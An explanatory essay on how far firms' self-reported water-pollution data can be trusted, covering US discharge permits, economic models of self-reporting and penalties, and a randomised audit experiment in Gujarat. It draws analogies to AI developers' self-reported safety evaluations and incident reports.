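# How far self-reported pollution data can be trusted, and what this implies for AI developers' safety evaluations and incident records

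## How firms report their own discharges and AI developers report on their own models

Under self-monitoring, a regulated firm takes and analyses the measurements that a regulator uses to judge its compliance. This is the normal way of policing water pollution in the United States. Factories, power plants and town sewage works sample their own wastewater, analyse it or pay a laboratory to do so, and send the figures to an agency that can fine them for any violations the figures show. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) similarly test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. In both fields, the organisation that knows most about the danger also has reasons to play it down, so readers need to know how far to trust a favourable report.

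### The permit

The Clean Water Act of 1972 made it unlawful to discharge pollutants into US waters without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the permit scheme, the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System, and has authorised 47 states to run all or part of it. Those states write the permits, inspect the plants and punish violations. About 335,000 facilities held active permits in fiscal year 2020, but only about 60,000 of them had to measure their pollutants and report the results, according to *EPA Needs to Better Assess and Disclose Quality of Compliance and Enforcement* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Builders, for instance, usually need a permit for the stormwater that runs off a construction site but do not have to sample it.

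A permit limit is the most of a given pollutant that a facility may discharge, and a measurement above it is an exceedance. The permit also fixes where, when and how the facility must sample. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010) advises the officials who draft permits to pick a sampling point where the wastewater is well mixed and to avoid the stretch just above a weir, where solids settle out. Officials set the sampling frequency case by case, requiring more samples if a facility's discharge varies a lot or its record is poor, and they weigh the cost to the facility. They also choose the type of sample, such as a grab sample, which is a single bottle filled within 15 minutes, or a composite sample, which combines many small portions over a longer period, usually a day, to give an average. The laboratory must use an EPA-approved test method where one exists.

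### One month at one plant

New Hampshire is one of the three states without an authorised programme, so EPA writes the permits there. The sewage works in the coastal town of Hampton has operated since April 1, 2026 under EPA's *Authorization to Discharge Under the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System* (2025) and discharges into an unnamed tributary of Tide Mill Creek.

One of its limits is for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen bacteria use over five days breaking down the waste in a sample. Water with a high oxygen demand can leave a creek without enough oxygen for its fish. Hampton's discharge may average no more than 30 milligrams per litre over a month, 45 over a week and 50 on any day. The plant must take a composite sample twice a week after the last stage of treatment, always at the same place and time and on the same days of the week. If the crew departs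 from this routine, the town must explain why in an attachment to its report.

Suppose the crew has settled on Tuesdays and Thursdays. June 2026 then has nine sampling days. On each of them the crew, or an automatic sampler, collects at least 24 portions over 24 hours, in proportion to the flow. An analyst measures the dissolved oxygen in the sample, leaves it for five days, measures again, corrects for dilution and for the bacteria added to start the process, and writes each number on a bench sheet. Say the nine results are 12, 18, 15, 22, 14, 19, 47, 41 and 16 milligrams per litre. (These figures are invented; the limits are real.)

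Someone at the plant then reduces the nine results to a monthly average of 22.7, a worst-week average of 44 and a worst-day figure of 47, all within the limits. The permit also caps the weight of the pollution. EPA's training slides, *Discharge Monitoring Reports* (2020), give the formula for pounds per day: concentration in milligrams per litre, times flow in millions of gallons a day, times 8.34. At a flow of 2.5 million gallons a day, Hampton's average load is about 473 pounds a day. The monthly average limit is 1,176 pounds a day, which is the load at the full permitted flow of 4.7 million gallons a day and an average concentration of 30.

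These numbers go into the discharge monitoring report, a regular form that lists a permit holder's measured discharges beside its limits. An official signs and certifies the report, and the town files it online, as EPA has required of most permit holders since December 2016. Hampton's December report is due on January 15, so on the same schedule its June report would be due on July 15. The figures go into EPA's national database, and the agency publishes compliance and enforcement data on a public website. However, EPA estimates that only about 70 percent of facilities have records complete enough for it to track whether they comply.

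The federal rules in the eCFR require a permit holder, such as a town, to keep its own monitoring records for at least three years. These records include the date, place and time of every sample, the names of the people who took and analysed it, the method, the result and the calibration of the instruments.

Hampton's hypothetical June report was clean, meaning it showed no exceedance. Nobody cheated, but the plant measured oxygen demand on only nine of thirty days. If a treatment tank had failed on Friday, June 26 and recovered by Monday, none of the nine measurements would have shown it. For chlorine, the permit's monthly limit is 7.5 micrograms per litre, but the compliance level is 30, so a plant that averages 25 files a clean report. EPA's policy is to put the calculated limit in the permit even where the approved methods cannot measure that low. A clean report on chlorine should still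 change a careful reader's estimate of what happened, but it rules out less than the printed limit suggests.

Plants must report spills more quickly. When a plant learns of a violation that may endanger health or the environment, it must tell the regulator within 24 hours and send a written account within five days. Hampton must also post most unauthorised discharges on a public website within a day and leave the notice up for a year.

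### Why regulators let polluters do the measuring

Eight of Hampton's limits cover things the plant must test at least twice a month, from acidity to copper. Together they require about 2,160 analyses a year for this one town, if the plant uses chlorine. GAO's *EPA Cannot Ensure the Accuracy of Self-Reported Compliance Monitoring Data* (1993) gives the high cost of inspections as the reason EPA has relied so heavily on firms' own figures. A plant that samples every week can also, in theory, give a fuller picture than an official who visits occasionally.

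The other two arguments are about behaviour. According to compliance theory, as GAO describes it, collecting and submitting the numbers forces senior managers to look at them, and managers who look will try to stay within the limits. Regulators also use the reports to decide where to send inspectors. This works well when a struggling plant reports its problems, but a plant that hides them becomes a lower priority for inspection, which is a good reason to have another source of information.

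Regulators have other evidence besides firms' own reports. EPA's *Monitoring and Reporting Requirements* (2015) distinguishes self-monitoring from compliance monitoring, in which officials sample the discharge themselves, often during an inspection. The law lets inspectors enter a plant at reasonable times, copy its records and take samples anywhere on the site. They can split a sample with the plant and send their half to a government laboratory, trace a reported figure back to the laboratory bench sheet, or look for odd patterns in years of reports. Employees and neighbours also phone in tips. All of these checks have gaps. GAO notes, for example, that an inspector who samples on a slow day will find no violation at a factory that breaks its limit only at peak production.

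### Four ways a report can mislead

Between the pipe and the regulator, things can go wrong at four points.

If a plant doesn't measure its discharge, the form is left with a gap or someone enters a plausible number. GAO's 1993 catalogue of falsification methods includes plants that report results without sampling and laboratories that record results without analysing anything, a practice known as "dry-labbing". In its *NPDES Reporting Requirements Handbook* (2013), EPA tells permit holders not to mark the "no discharge" box when the plant discharged but failed to sample. Some facilities never enter the reporting system. Kentucky taught more than 27,000 people to recognise unpermitted discharges, and the programme helped the state find over 200 of them between 1990 and 1992.

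Favourable sampling is choosing when, where or how to measure so that the result looks better than usual conditions. Every number in such a report can be accurate. GAO gives the examples of a plant that samples while it is discharging less waste than usual, and one that samples at a spot the discharge does not flow past. Hampton's fixed sampling days make this harder, but a crew that knows samples are taken on Tuesdays can run the plant more carefully on those days. Plants can also influence their monthly averages through the number of samples they take. EPA explains in its manual that if officials set a monthly limit assuming four samples, a plant that takes only one is more likely to exceed it, because it has no other results to offset a bad one. A plant with a bad result early in the month can therefore take extra samples on good days, report all of them and lower its average.

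Someone may alter the result by topping up the sample bottle from the tap, calibrating the instrument wrongly, or changing the number the laboratory sent back. In one case still under investigation in January 1993, employees at a power plant had allegedly diluted some samples with clean water and taken others from a holding pond just after clean water was added to it. Diluting the pond and then sampling it correctly is closer to favourable sampling than to alteration, though the two are not always easy to tell apart.

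A plant may also get an accurate result and not report it. Federal rules close the most obvious loophole by requiring a plant that tests more often than its permit demands to include the additional results in its report. But the rule applies only to tests by approved methods, so a manager can learn from a quick check by another method that the discharge looks bad, and that result will not enter the reported averages.

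### Error and intent

Self-reported data can be wrong even when no one lies. GAO's 1993 report lists honest errors in sampling and analysis, and separately lists ways to falsify results. Both lists include leaving an unstable sample unrefrigerated, holding it too long, and calibrating an instrument incorrectly. Each of these produces the same figure whether it was done by mistake or on purpose. EPA officials told GAO that if a plant holds a sample back until some compounds break down and writes a false time in the log, routine checks may never reveal it, and only a witness can.

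Ordinary mistakes can be large. EPA's 2020 training slides describe a laboratory that tested one day's sample for suspended solids twice and got 8.4 and then 2.0 milligrams per litre. The trainers also made a mistake in a webinar subtitled "Avoiding Common Mistakes". Their worked example for oxygen demand divides 295 by 300 and gets 0.95 instead of 0.98. Correcting this changes the final result from 2.45 to 2.37, unless 295 is a typo for 285.

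Ohio's experience suggests that slips like these may account for much of the bad data. In late 2007 the state introduced an online reporting system that guided plants through the form and emailed them within a day if a figure was over the limit, so that they could correct a typing mistake or deal with a real violation. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, cite a count of data errors that fell from about 50,000 a month to about 5,000. Errors that disappeared once the form was easier and plants were alerted to them were probably not lies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a dishonest plant could also respond to the email by replacing an accurate figure with a false one.

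The law distinguishes lies from carelessness, and anyone who falsifies a monitoring method faces up to two years in prison on a first conviction. For someone who wants to know what is in the creek, the direction of the error matters more than the motive. Transposed digits should raise figures about as often as they lower them, but a sample left in a warm van loses some of its unstable compounds, which makes the water look cleaner. Underreporting therefore means reporting less pollution than there was, whether through lying or carelessness.

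### What AI developers write about their models

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. Testers might give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or try to talk it into helping with a biological weapon. The score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. Developers run many of these tests themselves and bring in outsiders for others. They can compare the results with a danger threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy calls for stronger precautions.

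AI developers report their tests of a model in a document called a system card, usually at release. They also write the parts that summarise what outside testers found.

An incident report describes a case in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments, other developers and independent experts about deaths and serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure, cybersecurity incidents and other concrete harms, along with "near misses" in which the harm did not occur. Some laws now require such reports. Outsiders also write them. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, set up the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports by 2024. Kolt and colleagues point out that the database does not track near misses, because it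 is limited to tangible harm from systems already in use.

The table pairs the parts of the two systems by the job they do. Whether the pairs really match is a harder question.

| Water discharges | AI models |
|---|---|
| Permit limit | Danger threshold |
| Sample | Test run |
| Discharge monitoring report | System card |
| Spill | Incident |
| 24-hour notice and written account | Incident report |

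## Theory: when it pays a firm to report truthfully

Suppose a plant has broken its permit limit and the manager knows it. Reporting the exceedance brings a certain penalty. Hiding it brings a larger one, but only if the regulator finds out. A manager who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk will report if

penalty for a reported violation ≤ chance of detection × penalty for a concealed violation.

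In Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a firm reports a violation if r ≤ ps, where r is the penalty for a reported violation, p is the chance that an unreported one is detected, and s is the penalty if it is. For example, if r is $10,000 and s is $100,000, reporting pays if the chance of detection is at least 10%.

Suppose the regulator doubles the penalty for reported violations to 20 and changes nothing else. The threshold doubles to 20%, and every violator whose chance of detection lies between 10% and 20% stops reporting. The higher penalty also deters these plants less than it appears to. A plant with a 15% chance of detection, which used to report and pay 10, now hides the violation and pays 15 on average, not 20. To keep these plants reporting, the regulator has to raise the penalty for concealment in proportion or catch more concealers.

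Each penalty includes more than the fine. A reported exceedance can damage a firm's reputation and give its neighbours evidence for a lawsuit, which the Clean Water Act lets them bring. The fines alone can favour either honesty or concealment. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, notes that federal law then allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for breaking a limit and up to $10,000 for falsifying records, with prison possible for either. If regulators always imposed the maximum fines and nobody went to prison, a plant hiding one day's exceedance would risk $35,000 in fines to avoid $25,000, so reporting truthfully would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were above 71%.

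Regulators imposed fines far below the maximum. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites figures from Connecticut, where in an average year officials knew of about 800 violations and imposed 21 fines averaging $221, or less than $6 per known violation. With fines that low, a firm has little to fear from reporting a violation, but also little reason to obey the limit.

### A lower fine for a confession

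Kaplow and Shavell set out to explain why a regulator would offer violators a discount. In their basic model, everyone knows whether they have broken the rule, inspectors never make mistakes, and fines cost nothing to impose.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms are in violation. A regulator that inspects 10% of the firms at random makes 100 inspections, catches about 20 violators and fines each of them 100. If violators can instead report themselves and pay 10, all 200 do so (the model assumes that firms tell the truth when the two choices cost the same). The regulator then inspects 10% of the remaining 800 firms, which takes 80 inspections instead of 100. A violation still costs a firm 10 on average, so the discount doesn't weaken deterrence, and the regulator collects the same 2,000 in fines. Firms that dislike risk are better off because they pay a known sum instead of risking a fine of 100.

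In this model, all 80 inspected firms are innocent. The regulator must still inspect them, because guilty firms would stop confessing if inspections ended. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare this to keeping an army in peacetime, and they think advocates of self-reporting tend to forget the cost.

If violations differ in seriousness, a firm might admit a small one to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell propose inspecting firms more often the less they admit. Suppose a firm pays 10 if it reports the worst violation and 4 if it reports a minor one, and no firm can pay more than 100 in total. Firms that report nothing then face a 10% chance of inspection. A firm that disguises the worst violation as a minor one saves 6 and risks paying another 96, so a 6.25% chance of inspection is enough to discourage it. Firms that admit to the worst violation need no inspection.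 Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, reach a related result for a regulator and a firm that deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, inspections come in regular cycles, and the regulator suspends them while the firm is reporting itself out of compliance.

Inspectors miss some violations. If they miss a fifth, inspecting 10% of firms gives only an 8% chance of detection. To keep firms reporting, the regulator must then either inspect 12.5% of them or cut the penalty for reported violations to 8. Kaplow and Shavell also allow for the cost of collecting fines. At a 10% inspection rate, self-reporting saves money only if collecting a fine costs less than a ninth of what an inspection does.

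Real violators may keep quiet for several reasons. The penalty discount for self-reporting may be too small. A firm may underestimate the risk of being caught, or not know that a chemical it uses is regulated. Some violators also know that they are unlikely to be caught. A regulator usually sets one scale of penalties for everyone, but the manager of a remote plant with an underwater outfall knows the odds of detection at that plant. The violations missing from the reports will therefore tend to be the ones that are hardest for inspectors to find.

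Arun Malik, in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), drops the assumption that punishment is free. In Malik's model, sanctions and audits both cost money, pollution depends partly on chance, and monitoring is inaccurate. Heyes explains that a regulator that requires self-reports can audit less often but has to punish more often. In the example of 1,000 firms, self-reporting saves 20 inspections and adds 180 penalties. Andarge (2020), in *The Role of Information in Policy Implementation*, adds that accepting more penalties in return for fewer audits is more likely to be worthwhile if monitoring is inaccurate or the law keeps the maximum penalty low. Whether self-reporting is worthwhile in Malik's model depends on costs that differ from one agency to another.

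### How much to admit

Discharges can exceed the legal limit by different amounts, so a firm that reports an exceedance can still understate its size. In Harford's model, a firm chooses both how much to pollute and how much to report. It always pays a fine on the excess it admits. If the regulator discovers that the firm hid some of the excess, the firm also pays the fine it had avoided and a further penalty for underreporting.

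In an invented example, a plant would discharge 100 units of pollution if it made no effort to reduce it. Removing the first unit costs $1, the second $2, and so on. The limit is 30 units, and the fine is $40 for each unit above it. The regulator discovers underreporting one time in five. When it does, the plant pays an extra penalty of $8 times the square of the number of hidden units.

This plant discharges 60 units and reports 50. If the amount it hides stays fixed, each extra unit of pollution adds one unit to the report and $40 to the fine, so the plant cleans up until the next unit would cost more than $40 to remove. It decides separately how much to hide. Hiding one more unit saves the $40 fine four times in five, or $32 on average. Once the plant is hiding 10 units, the expected extra penalty also rises by $32 per unit, so it stops there.

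| | Discharged | Reported | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Fine rises from $40 to $48 a unit | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| Detection rises from one in five to one in three | 60 | 55 | 5 |

A higher fine reduces water pollution but makes the reports less accurate. Better detection makes the reports more accurate without changing the amount of pollution, so anyone who looked only at the reports would think that pollution had gone up.

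This separation holds only if the fine is proportional to the excess. If the fine per unit rises with the size of the violation, the firm cuts pollution until the cost of removing one more unit equals a weighted average of two fine rates. The rate at the true excess is weighted by the chance of detection, and the rate at the reported excess by the chance of escape. Stricter checks on reports then usually reduce pollution as well. Harford finds one exception, in which heavier penalties for underreporting can lead a firm to pollute more because the chance of detection rises steeply with the amount hidden.

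The separation also fails when the expected penalty for underreporting is so low that the firm reports no violation. If the penalty in the example falls to a quarter of its level, the plant discharges about 64 units, more than twice its limit of 30, and reports exactly 30. Better detection does reduce this plant's pollution, because the plant hides every unit it discharges above the limit.

### Lower fines and more repairs

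Harford's model leaves out what happens after a report. In practice, a firm that admits to a broken treatment system usually has to fix it. In *Truth or Consequences?* (1996; journal version 1999), Livernois and McKenna include this requirement in their model and find that lower fines for violations can produce more compliance.

Heyes explains the idea with a pollution-control machine that comes unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports this has to plug the machine back in, while a firm that hides it saves the expense and goes on polluting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under a high fine 20 of 100 machines come unplugged and 4 firms report it, which leaves 16 polluting. With no fine, firms are less careful and 30 machines come unplugged, but 24 firms report it, which leaves only 6 polluting. Livernois and McKenna conclude that under plausible conditions the cheapest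 way to hold pollution at a given level is to set no fine for the violation itself.

Their result holds only if the regulator can make firms carry out repairs and hiding a violation is still risky. It fails if the lower fine tempts more firms to stop complying than it persuades to report. It also matters whether a prompt report reduces the harm. Heyes mentions that oil tanker captains may keep quiet about a spill if the penalty is too heavy, which delays the clean-up.

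### Firms with a record

Most firms seem to comply with their pollution limits even when the fines are as small as Connecticut's. Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group based on their last inspection. It moves violators in the lenient group to the strict group without fining them, and it imposes the maximum fine on violators in the strict group. A firm gets out of the strict group by passing an inspection.

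Suppose compliance costs a firm 15 a year and the law caps the fine at 10. A regulator that fined every violator every year would get no compliance. Suppose instead that the regulator inspects half of the lenient group and all of the strict group each year. A firm that always violates ends up in the strict group for good and pays 10 a year. A firm that complies only when it is in the strict group spends, on average, two years in the lenient group at no cost and then one year in the strict group paying 15 to comply, which averages 5 a year. The firm will therefore choose to comply one year in three, on average, and will never pay a fine.

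Harrington's model relies on inspections, but sorting firms in the same way also affects whether it pays a firm to confess. With the earlier penalties of 10 for confessing and 100 for being caught, honest reporting pays if the chance of being caught is above 10%. That threshold changes if being placed in the strict group costs a firm another 15. If violators go there whether they confess or are caught, confessing costs 25 and concealment risks 115, so the threshold rises to about 22%. If only firms caught concealing violations go there, it falls to about 9%. A regulator that targets known violators can therefore discourage reporting unless it treats firms that confess more leniently than those it catches.

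Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999) reconsiders Harrington's paper in one of the same name, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, and shows that the results may not hold without those assumptions. According to Andarge, Raymond finds that the regulator should forgive a first violation if many firms have high compliance costs, but impose the maximum fine immediately if many have low costs. The scheme also requires the regulator to be able to forgive violations, which it cannot do if a neighbour can sue. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory (*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*), people changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts.

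Economists also disagree about which firms regulators should target. Shimshack and Ward (2018) find that under the Clean Water Act one more sanction deters ten times as many violations if regulators direct it at firms that seldom offend, mainly because regulators rarely have to carry out a threat against such firms. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) estimate that ending the escalating treatment of repeat offenders under the Clean Air Act would greatly increase both emissions and the number of serious violators. These findings can both be right, since the first is about where to direct an extra sanction and the second is about abolishing a system of escalating sanctions.

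### The incentive not to look

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm knows what it discharged. But a firm that investigates its own pollution can be fined for what it finds. During an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

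Their explanation starts with the evidence that an investigation leaves, such as memos, computer files and employees who know what it found. Suppose a leak does $100 of harm and would cost $60 to repair. The regulator finds 30% of leaks at firms that have investigated and 15% at firms that haven't. The fine must be about $333 for a firm that knows about its leak to take the full $100 into account, because 30% of $333 is $100. The firm will then make the repair, since $60 is less than the $100 it expects to pay in fines.

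A firm that hasn't looked faces only a 15% chance of the same fine, or $50 on average. If there is a leak, looking for it will lead to a $60 repair, so the firm is better off not looking, even if the test is free. The incentive not to look is stronger for leaks whose repair would cost more than the harm they do. Finding one of those doubles the firm's expected fine from $50 to $100, and the leak continues.

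In principle the regulator could fix this by fining firms that never investigated twice as much, about $667, so that both kinds expect to pay $100. But it rarely knows who has investigated. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using the paper trail as a clue. In their example, revealing documents play a part in 70% of the cases against firms that investigated and in 20% of the cases against firms that didn't. A fine of eight times the harm when there are no such documents, and one and a third times the harm when there are, gives both kinds of firm an expected fine equal to the harm. (The paper's text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and a third.)

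A simpler approach is to reward disclosure. Since 1995 EPA has waived the punitive part of the fine for firms that find a violation through a systematic audit, disclose it promptly and correct it within 60 days, provided that it isn't a repeat offence and hasn't caused serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may respond by admitting only their milder violations, to keep inspectors away from the serious ones. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the policy were failures of reporting or record-keeping, against 17.0% in ordinary enforcement. Guerrero and Innes find that state laws granting limited immunity for self-audits tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

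A permit requires a plant to test for listed pollutants on a schedule, but the plant still has an incentive to avoid other tests, including tests for unlisted chemicals or on unscheduled days. Because a federal rule requires plants to report the results of extra tests, a manager who suspects a problem with Friday discharges has a reason not to take extra samples on Fridays.

### When silence is bad news

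When disclosure is voluntary, readers have to interpret silence. Suppose five factories discharge 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units of a chemical. Each knows its own figure, can publish it with proof, and wants the public to think it is clean. If they all stay silent, the public assumes each discharges the average, which is 30, so the factories at 10 and 20 publish. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the factory at 30 publishes too. That raises the average to 45, and the factory at 40 publishes. Only the factory at 50 stays silent, and the public can infer from its silence that it is the dirtiest. Economists call this process unravelling.

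The argument holds only if every factory has a figure and the public knows that it does. As Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, a firm that never investigated has nothing to disclose. Suppose there are many factories, spread evenly over the same five levels, and only half of them have tested. The tested factories at 10, 20 and 30 publish their figures. Those at 40 and 50 stay silent, and the public can't tell them apart from the untested ones. The average discharge of all the silent factories is about 34. Silence is still slightly bad news, since the overall average is 30, but the tested factory at 50 now looks much better than it is.

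Unravelling also fails if publishing is costly. A factory with a fairly low pollution figure may keep it private if any figure above zero could bring a fine or a lawsuit. Unravelling fails too if nobody can verify the figures, because every factory can then publish a low one, whether or not it is true.

### What a clean report is worth

When reporting is compulsory, a firm that wants to hide a violation files a clean report instead of staying silent. A clean report is stronger evidence of compliance when fewer firms are in violation and when more of those firms admit their violations.

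Suppose again that 200 of the 1,000 firms are in violation, and that no innocent firm reports a violation by mistake. If 90% of violators report, the other 20 file clean reports, as do the 800 innocent firms. A firm with a clean report therefore has a 2.4% chance (20 in 820) of being in violation.

| Share of violators that report | Clean reports | Violators among them | Chance of violation behind a clean report |
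|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 940 | 140 | 15% |
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

In general, if v is the share of firms in violation and q is the share of violators that report, the chance that a firm with a clean report is in violation is v(1 − q) / [v(1 − q) + (1 − v)]. In the last row the reader has learned nothing, because the chance of violation was already 20% before the reports came in. A clean report is also weaker evidence of compliance in an industry where more firms are in violation. If half of all firms are in violation and 90% of those report, the chance is about 9%.

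The share of violators that report depends on the penalties. Suppose the 200 violators' chances of detection are spread evenly between 0 and 40%. If the penalty is 10 for a reported violation and 100 for an unreported one that is detected, the three-quarters of violators whose chance of detection is above 10% report, and a firm that files a clean report still has a 5.9% chance of being in violation. If the regulator raises the penalty for reported violations to 20, only half of the violators report and that chance rises to 11%, unless the higher penalty also deters many violations. Inspections may not reveal the problem. With the lower penalty, 50 violators file clean reports, but their chance of detection averages only 5%, so the regulator would expect to catch two or three of them.

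Not every firm calculates whether truthful reporting pays. Heyes notes that economists' estimates of how reporting responds to enforcement usually predict some honest reporting even without enforcement. Some managers are honest, and some firms have customers or employees who won't tolerate lying, which increases the share of firms that report exceedances. Failure to detect exceedances reduces that share, because a plant that missed one files the same clean report as a plant that hid one.

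### Why an admission is more credible

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an innocent firm that confessed would pay a penalty and gain nothing, so only violators report violations. Innocent firms and dishonest violators both file clean reports. An admission therefore proves that a violation occurred, even in an industry where most violators lie.

Mistakes make admissions only slightly less reliable. Suppose that 1% of the 800 innocent firms report an exceedance because someone mistyped a number. If 90% of the 200 violators report, there are 188 admissions, of which 96% are true. If only 30% of violators report, the share falls to 88%. A firm might also confess falsely on purpose. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a firm that fears it has a serious problem, but hasn't looked, might invent a moderate one to distract the regulator.

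The size of an admitted violation deserves less trust. In the first row of the Harford example, the plant admits to being 20 units over its limit when it is 30 over. An admitted figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

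## Randomised experiments on audits, inspections and reports

In theory, reports become more accurate when false ones are more likely to be discovered. Ordinary records are a poor test of this because regulators often watch a plant closely when they already distrust it. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning stricter checks to plants at random. Four economists ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat, where outside auditors measure plants' pollution.

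### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to commission yearly audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of public policy. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

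As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed its certificate to be withdrawn if it filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the audits too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up, but the court refused.

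In a 2012 draft of the paper, Duflo and colleagues modelled the price of a false report in such a market. A lenient auditor attracts more clients but risks losing its certificate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that future business is worth 100 to an auditor with a reputation for leniency and 80 to an honest one. If q is the chance that the board discovers a false report, filing one costs the auditor 100q in expected future business and gains it 20, so it will charge 100q − 20 more for a false report than for a true one. When q is 5%, a false report is 15 cheaper than a true one. When q is 60%, it is 40 more expensive, and a plant will pay the extra 40 only if cleaning up and paying the fine would each cost more than that.

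### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of capital each, and roughly nine in ten of those that filed audits made textiles. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants were randomly assigned to a reformed system, while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

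Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of the results. Staff from engineering colleges then backchecked a fifth of the readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

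Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system. The researchers had not told auditors that this could happen, and they did not pass the results to the board.

### How much the auditors had hidden

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found only 41% of plants within the limit and 19% in that band. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors probably made clean plants look dirtier than they were, because measuring a very low level properly costs more than writing down a number just under the limit.

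The pattern was similar across all the air and water pollutants in the study.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Backchecks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about four-fifths. It also made a report of compliance much more reliable. If the backchecks are right, at least a third of the readings that auditors reported as within the limit (28.8 out of 84.5) were false under the old system, compared with at least about 8% under the reform.

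Some of the gap could come from favourable sampling. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its equipment properly for the day, and an honest auditor would then record a figure that an unannounced backcheck would contradict. Plants under the reform also knew the dates and had more reason to prepare, but their gap was only about 5 points, so invented or altered numbers are a better explanation for most of the other 23 points. The 28.8-point figure may not hold exactly across all plants under the old system, because the researchers chose which of them to backcheck partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems.

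The reform improved the accuracy of auditors' readings less than that of their compliance verdicts. Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks, and the reform removed nearly 70% of that shortfall. The team wrote in the 2012 draft that the reform "essentially eliminates this bias", but dropped the claim from the published article. Pollution levels were often far above the limits. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, backchecks of biochemical oxygen demand averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30, the same number as Hampton's monthly average limit.

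### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, but they can still rule out some explanations. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reform than under the other system. The reform therefore can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors. The extra income alone can't have made auditors more careful either, because a firm could have spent it on better work for all its clients.

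When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the reform jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which is some evidence that the bonus itself had an effect. However, every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for it at the same time, so anything else that changed for those auditors at the start of 2010 could have contributed. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how pollution would have changed without the bonus.

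The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. After a recent backcheck of one of its clients, an audit firm reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because it realised that backchecks could happen there too.

There is no such separate evidence for random assignment and central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue, plausibly, that each part depends on the others, but the experiment didn't test this. They reason that an auditor could take a higher fee without measuring anything. Backchecks would have little effect if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work, and so would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

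### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research centre that worked on the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Air pollution fell by too little to distinguish from chance.

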